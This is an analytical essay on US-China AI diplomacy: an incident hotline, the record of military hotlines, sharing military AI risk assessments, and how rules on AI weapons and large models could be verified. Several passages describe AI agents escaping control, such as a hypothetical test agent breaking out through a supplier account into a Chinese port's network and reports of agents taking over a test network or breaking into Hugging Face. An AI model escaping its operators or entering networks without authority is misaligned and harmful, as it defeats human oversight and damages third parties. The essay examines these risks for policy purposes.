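Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The link between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, was actually a teleprinter, because written messages were easier to translate accurately. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. American carriers sent aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain their purpose to Moscow, because Soviet officers could see the aircraft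 but could not tell why they were flying.

An AI incident channel would serve the same purpose. Suppose an American military unit is testing an AI agent against a copy of a foreign network, and the agent escapes through a supplier's account into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers find it four hours later. Without a message from the United States, they have to guess whether the port is the first target of an attack.

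The governments would first have to agree on what triggers a message. Berkowitz wrote that this was unclear when they announced the channel, and it apparently still is. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could serve as a model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could similarly list events, such as an agent entering another country's network without authority, or one that its operators can no longer stop. The threshold would have to be high enough to avoid overwhelming the duty officers with reports of minor faults, but low enough to include the port case.

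Somebody must then send the message. The people who notice first may work for a company, which would have to tell its government before the government could tell Beijing or Washington. A report about a military system would have to go up the chain of command, in China probably as far as the Central Military Commission. GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over the British test network in less than a day, so a warning delayed a day by these steps could easily arrive too late. According to EconoTimes, public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

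A useful message about the port would contain at least:

- which systems the agent has reached, and since when
- whether it is still running
- how the other side can recognise and block it
- what the sender is doing to stop it
- whether an armed force, a company or somebody unknown was operating it.

Telling the Chinese engineers how to recognise the agent would help them most, but it would also be the riskiest information for the Americans to share, because the same details could reveal how American cyber tools work and which flaws those tools exploit.

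This is the main reason a government might stay silent. If it puts the chance of discovery at 20%, the expected damage from silence is a fifth of what a discovered and unexplained intrusion would do. Sending a message makes discovery certain and reveals part of the tool. At those odds, a purely self-interested government would report the incident only if being caught without an explanation would harm it more than five times as much as owning up. It would readily report an agent that had just blacked out a city, but would usually stay silent about a quiet one in a military network, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous.

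Governments also fear embarrassment and claims for compensation. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments wrote a convention on early notification. It specifies what a report must contain, but lets governments decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI channel could easily end up with the same exception for military systems.

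The side receiving a warning would find it hard to trust, because a real attacker could also claim that the attack was an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim found the intrusion and contained instructions that worked. Regular messages about small incidents would also help, since each side would learn how reliable the other's reports were.

Some people in Beijing seem to have thought about these details. In October, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It wanted the governments to agree first on a definition of "major risk", and then on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to report. A Chinese source close to the negotiations had told the account that time was very short in September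 and that specific issues would wait for November.

These requests are more demanding than anything in the official texts, but they are not an official Chinese position. The account's examples are models that escape or get out of control, with no mention of weapons.

### The record of military hotlines

China and the United States already have crisis hotlines, but the Chinese side has often not used them when Americans wanted to talk. The hotline between the leaders' offices dates from 1998, and the two defence ministries agreed on another in 2008. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. American officials spent hours trying to reach somebody in authority in Beijing.

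The newer link didn't solve the problem. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, had complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. By the Pentagon's count, China refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior leaders between 2021 and 2023.

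These are mostly American accounts, and China has its own explanation. It treats military talks as part of the political relationship and suspends them to show displeasure, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Chinese officials also say that American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China, and that a hotline might encourage them by making these operations safer. The argument has some logic, but it is a poor reason not to answer the hotline after an accident.

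Chinese officers' lack of authority is probably also part of the problem. Few would want to answer a call and explain an incident before the leadership had decided how to explain it. A defence minister outside the Central Military Commission is badly placed to help. Better phone equipment wouldn't change this, but agreed forms and a duty officer with standing permission to acknowledge messages might help a little.

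Calls have worked when both sides wanted them to. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021. A channel can correct this sort of mistake well, because one side holds a specific false belief and someone on the other side has the rank to deny it.

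Dong has both held and refused talks with his American counterparts. In April 2024 he spoke to Austin by video, the first conversation between the countries' defence chiefs in about 17 months. That November, four days after Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in Lima, he refused to meet Austin in Laos, and China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In late 2025 he met Hegseth in Malaysia, and Hegseth said they had agreed to set up military channels to calm any problems that arose. The September summit's promise to "accelerate" work on crisis communications suggests those channels were still unfinished almost a year later.

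An AI channel between trade officials might avoid some of these problems, because they would not use it to discuss Taiwan or surveillance flights. But a rogue agent in a port would look like a security crisis within minutes, and China has tended to stop answering during such crises.

### Do these steps answer Dong's request?

On a generous reading, what the two countries have agreed covers nearly everything Dong asked for, which was security dialogues, the study of risk, shared experience and rules. The new dialogue covers risks, Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would share experience, and the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen is at least the beginning of a rule. A channel for civilian AI would also be useful to armed forces, because an escaped company agent, like those that broke into Hugging Face, could alarm an army as much as a military agent could. Diplomats often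 begin with the easier subject so that officials know each other before they reach the harder one.

Even so, the dialogue would be weak evidence of Dong's influence, because the governments were planning it by July, two months before he spoke, and he addressed his appeal to every country.

The sceptical reading is stronger for now. The agreed texts don't commit either armed force to discuss its own systems, and the officials known to be running the dialogue are trade negotiators. Nothing published would require the Pentagon to tell China that Maven had repeatedly misidentified a type of building, or require the PLA to report a drone swarm that failed to respond to a recall order. The one item about the use of force rests on an American minister's interview, in three versions. If Shenzhen was the promised November exchange, the dialogue has not yet reached the testing methods that Bessent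 wanted to discuss.

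## Could rival armed forces share risk assessments and check each other's compliance?

Dong asked countries both to assess the risks of AI and to write rules. Sharing risk assessments takes much less trust than checking whether a rival follows the rules. An armed force can describe how it tests target-recognition software without showing a rival the software. To prove that it obeys a limit on that software, it would usually have to let the rival inspect the software itself, which is what it most wants to hide.

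### What armies could tell each other

Rival armed forces could exchange definitions, categories of failure, test methods and accident reports. They would probably learn the most from accident reports, though sharing definitions reveals the least.

A shared list of failure categories would let one army learn from another's mistakes without knowing which weapon was involved. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides technical failures into errors that engineers can identify, errors they can't explain, and natural distortion of signals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, replying in the same essay, wants a log of every case when a system behaves very differently from what its users expected, such as a missile defence that fails to recognise an incoming threat.

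Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden and also contributed to the essay, suggests that each side explain how it tests and documents military AI without sharing code. For example, the United States could tell China that it tests target recognisers on decoys, farm machinery and vehicles under snow, and that it reports the share of false alarms expected when real targets are rare. Reporting that share would have exposed the "99% accurate" recogniser described earlier. The PLA could copy these tests without learning how American software scored. Each side would still have to edit its list of tests before sharing it, because an army that tests mostly on pictures of landing beaches reveals where it expects to fight.

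An accident report could leave out the date, the place and how well the sensors performed, but keep the sequence of mistakes. If the press accounts of Minab are right, a useful report would explain why an old record still marked the school as military, how much time the reviewers had, and which check would have caught the error. None of this would reveal the quality of American satellite imagery to a rival. But the information might be used as evidence in a war crimes case, and the Pentagon hasn't released it even to the American public.

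The country receiving such reports also couldn't tell what the sender had left out. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. But they warn that it may be impossible to show that a government has withheld nothing. They also note that states have not consistently reported outbreaks under the World Health Organization's rules.

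Rival armed forces cannot yet produce a joint risk assessment with agreed probabilities because, according to Sisson, there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-driven military crisis is. She suggests that governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Two armies could use either method to agree on which dangers to discuss first without agreeing on how likely they are.

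One objection to sharing test methods is that it would improve the rival's weapons. A better-tested Chinese target-recognition system would make fewer mistakes in peacetime, but it would also help China hit more American ships in a war. A 1999 American law already bars the Pentagon from exchanges that would inappropriately expose the PLA to subjects such as surveillance and advanced combat operations.

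Rivals have accepted this sort of trade-off before, though. Harack and colleagues note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without a code. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides gave each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and any equipment needed to play it back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on civilian and military AI, cites this as a precedent. Pakistan was warier when the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology with it, because it feared Washington could use the technology to disable Pakistani weapons. An army would have the same worry about safety software written by its rival, which is a good reason to exchange methods instead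 of programs.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Some of this work is already happening unofficially. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019 (Brookings, 2025). Kahl has led the American side in recent years. Diplomats use the term *Track II* for meetings like these, between experts and former officials who can't negotiate for their governments. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre.

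Their best-known product is a set of glossaries. Each team wrote its own definitions and published them separately, though China Daily called the result a "shared glossary". The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared in August 2024 and is explicitly unofficial. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added nine terms to its glossary a month later and one more in January 2026.

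Keeping the definitions separate was sensible, because a compromise would have hidden the disagreements. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can override it. A loitering munition with a recall button would count as autonomous. China's proposed ban covers only weapons that nobody can stop. If both governments promised to keep "autonomous weapons" out of an area of sea, the Americans might think the promise covered the munition while the Chinese might think it didn't.

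Some of the definitions would make poor triggers for official action. The American team defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of permanently harming at least 20% of a nation's population, or making at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, the population threshold is about 68 million people, and a nuclear explosion in one city would probably meet neither threshold.

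The glossary can also help officials prepare for talks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, called the Biden administration's only round of official AI talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Diplomats could settle some of those differences beforehand with a list of terms and known disagreements. R. David Edelman, another American participant, said the unofficial talks also let people explore ideas while governments remain able to deny the results.

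There is less evidence that the dialogue has changed what either armed force does. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the Tsinghua collection that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons five years after the dialogue began, but ordinary diplomacy could also have produced that agreement. The experts also lack information such as the PLA's accident reports, so they can't exchange it.

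Some of the Chinese participants want to move more slowly than Dong's appeal suggests. Qi favours limited sharing of testing practices, perhaps in the future. Sun prefers deepening the principles the two governments already share to "rushing into substantive military dialogues". He thinks civilian AI offers more room for cooperation.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable test. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches an answer, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that every expert would accept.

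Software is harder to inspect than missiles, which take a factory to build and don't change after inspectors leave. It can be copied in seconds, and a technician can replace it through a cable or radio link. Thorough inspection would also reveal secrets, because inspectors who tested target-recognition software enough to know what it attacks would learn which paint or decoy fools it.

Suppose a treaty bans drone software that keeps attacking after it loses contact with the operator, and a country secretly installs it on 100 of its 1,000 drones. If inspectors check 20 of the drones at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one violation, a risk few governments would want to take.

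The 88% figure generously assumes that the country cheats on a large scale and that inspectors always recognise the forbidden software. If only 10 drones carried the software, the chance of finding any would fall to about 18%, and the inspectors would have to open about 190 drones to get back to 88%. If they missed the software half the time, their chance in the original case would drop to about 64%.

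The bigger problem is that the country could install the forbidden software the day after an inspection. Ten technicians who need six minutes per drone could install it on the whole fleet in ten hours. A clean result would then no longer show that the country was complying, though any violation the inspectors had found would still be evidence of cheating. Frequent surprise visits would help, because the country would have to keep removing the software and putting it back. But it would also have to let foreign officers onto its drone bases at short notice, and it would almost certainly stop doing so in a war.

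### Declarations about nuclear command

Each government could list the steps in its nuclear warning and command systems that use AI, and name the decisions it reserves for people. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear use. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic and suggests that the two countries go through them step by step to find the specific risks and agree on red lines.

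A declaration gives a rival's intelligence agencies a concrete claim to compare with what they find, and it might make officials at home check which systems use AI. But it detects almost nothing by itself, and it misses anything the government leaves out. It could also help an attacker, because a country that admits to using AI to combine its radar data has told its rival where false data would do the most damage. Governments are therefore likely to accept only quite general declarations.

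Kahl suggests a different promise, that rival governments will not use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. A government could discover some violations on its own networks, but it would struggle to prove who was responsible, and any intrusion that stayed hidden would go unpunished.

### Records of human approval

Armed forces could keep secure records showing that a person approved each attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) worked on this idea early in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that such records could help prove that uncrewed vehicles attacked under human control.

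A modern version could work as follows:

1. For each attack, a computer records what the operator saw, when they approved it and what the weapon did.
2. It turns the record into a short code, a *cryptographic fingerprint*. Nobody can work out the record from the code, but changing one character of the record changes the code completely.
3. The armed force sends the fingerprint to its rival or a neutral body that day, and keeps the record.
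4. Months or years later, inspectors choose some attacks at random, ask for the records and check that they still match the fingerprints.

One fingerprint can cover a whole day's records, so the rival need not learn how many weapons are in use. The delay protects current operations. The method would detect a record that someone had altered afterwards or an attack that nobody had approved. The country under attack knows when and where weapons hit it, so it could ask for the matching records.

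The two sides could also use the method to check compliance with a minimum review time. Suppose both required ten minutes of human review for each target that software recommends. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take about 167 hours of work, or seven reviewers on duty at all times. A large armed force could easily provide that many reviewers, and the records would show whether it had done the required reviews.

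But a record can be false from the start. An officer could let a program press the button, or press it while looking at something else, and the fingerprint would still match. Sun writes more generally that the human role is often only formal approval, and that governments must be able to show that human control is real. Harack and colleagues add that a weapon deployed for months might not have room to store everything. Human inspectors reading a force's records would also learn about its equipment and methods.

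In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose using records together with routine inspections and national intelligence, and expect this to reveal any violation large enough to matter strategically. That is plausible for a big arsenal but optimistic for a software change that would not show up in satellite images.

### Inspecting the weapons themselves

Inspectors could check a drone's wiring instead of its software. If the AI chip can't fire the weapon without an outside signal, the drone can't attack alone. Harack and colleagues point out that a country could cheat by having a program somewhere else send the signal. Even then, the drone would need a working radio link, which an enemy can jam, so the rule would still limit the weapon. Mechanics could rewire the drone after the inspection, but battlefield wreckage might reveal the change.

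Inspectors could also check that a drone has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. This check would work better for cheap drones than for expensive ones, and it would probably become less reliable as engineers got good target-recognition software to run on smaller chips.

Both checks seem technically possible. The main difficulty is political, because an enemy could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to defeat it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the related point that checking for one kind of weapon can reveal which other kinds an armed force has.

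In a more ambitious approach, experts would test an AI model once, in secure conditions, and inspectors would then use a fingerprint of the model to confirm that each weapon contains it. This would solve the update problem in the drone example, provided nobody could fake the fingerprint. But the hardware doesn't exist yet, and Harack and colleagues guess that it might take several years of focused work to develop. One version would lock the model into the weapon permanently. Armies would strongly object to that, because they update software often and may need to do so within days when an enemy changes its jamming.

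It is also unclear what to test the model for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists as an open question whether arms control commitments can be turned into rules that a machine can check. This is probably possible for "no attack without an operator's signal", but almost certainly not for "no excessive harm to civilians", which depends on the military value of each target. Harack and colleagues rate the overall prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

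### Counting chips and watching data centres

Governments are more likely to be able to verify rules on the largest AI systems, because these need thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track them from the factory to the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this, physical inspection and tamper-proof devices on the chips. In June 2025, it estimated that secure versions of the devices were at least two years away. The draft treaty on superintelligence would add continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips.

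Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Each country would send scrambled records of its computations to a jointly monitored facility, where programs would check them without revealing the contents to anyone. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Nobody has built such a facility for rival governments, and Harack and colleagues admit it isn't yet clear that one is possible.

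This kind of monitoring could detect the training of a new leading model, and perhaps the use of thousands of chips to run AI agents in a cyber operation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out more than 20 mechanisms in six layers, all for large-scale AI, so they would do little to monitor the software in a drone.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose engineers train a small targeting model by showing it 100,000 pictures 100 times each, and each showing takes 250 billion calculations. The total is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which a chip doing 100 trillion useful calculations a second would finish in about seven hours. Training a leading language model can take 10²⁶ calculations or more, at least 40 million times as many. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of a country's million AI chips, the missing 1,000 would be far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable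 time, but a thousand times as many as the targeting model needs.

Chip monitoring would also miss much of the military use of large models. An army can download a trained model, as PLA units do with DeepSeek's, and the same data centre can both translate hospital records and sort targets. China would have its own reason to distrust the monitoring, because the United States already tracks advanced chips to keep them from Chinese buyers.

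### Are unverifiable rules useless?

Sceptics argue that a rule nobody can check only restrains honest countries, but governments have often accepted such rules. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. The centre sees this as a warning to optimists about AI. But the figure doesn't show how often countries broke the rules, and two agreements from 1972 had very different results.

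In May 1972 the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of collisions and mock attacks. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together. It provided for no inspectors. Captains reported violations, naval attachés passed on the complaints, and the two navies met every year to discuss them. By most accounts dangerous incidents became much rarer, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

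It worked without inspectors largely because the victim of a violation could see it happen. Armed forces could write similar rules for AI, such as requiring uncrewed aircraft to stay at least 500 metres from crewed ones. A pilot could measure the distance without knowing anything about the software. Kahl's proposal that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters is harder to check, because the pilot can see a missile but not whether a person approved its launch.

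Being able to see violations doesn't ensure compliance, though. China and the United States agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. The Soviet navy wanted the 1972 agreement to work, whereas China may see some risk as useful for discouraging American surveillance flights near its coast.

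The Biological Weapons Convention, which also opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

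This is good evidence for the sceptics, because the convention did not stop a determined government. It also shows that a more closed country can hide violations more easily, so China could probably conceal a breach of an AI rule better than the United States could.

But Harack and colleagues write that the United States and other great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. This was partly because they considered biological weapons less useful than chemical or nuclear ones. They also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of their biotechnology companies. By contrast, governments did not agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades.

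So a rule without verification can be worth having if a country could tolerate the other side breaking it. A country would lose little by accepting a rule on peacetime encounters, even if the other side sometimes broke it. But a secret advantage in choosing targets could decide a battle over Taiwan, so neither armed force would slow its own targeting just because the other promised to do the same.

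### Which rules would be easiest to check

The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest and assumes both governments cooperate to a reasonable degree. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

| Rank | Possible rule | How a rival could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncrewed ships and aircraft keep a set distance from crewed ones | Radar, cameras and the crews themselves | Whether a person or software caused a violation |
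| 2 | Advance notice of large drone exercises | Satellites and radar | Small exercises and simulations |
| 3 | Regular exchange of test methods and accident reports | Whether the reports arrive, and whether the methods work | Accidents that the sender leaves out |
| 4 | Limits on training the largest AI models | Monitoring of chips and data centres, after years of preparation | Small models and hidden chips |
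| 5 | Human approval, with a minimum review time, for each strike | Fingerprinted records that inspectors read later | Careless or faked approval |
| 6 | No drone software that attacks without an operator | Inspection of wiring and, one day, of model fingerprints | Software or wiring that changes after the inspection |
| 7 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Declarations and intelligence | Almost everything inside the system |

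A rule's place in the ranking is a poor guide to its value. The first two rules could prevent a collision or a false alarm, but they would not have protected the school in Minab. The fifth comes closest to addressing that problem, and it is specific enough for engineers to build the records before governments agree on who may read them.

The promise not to let software decide on a nuclear strike is almost impossible to check, but each government has a strong reason to keep it whatever its rival does. A leader who broke it would give up control over the most important decision of their life. A government would be most likely to break the promise if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, and verification would do little to reduce that fear.
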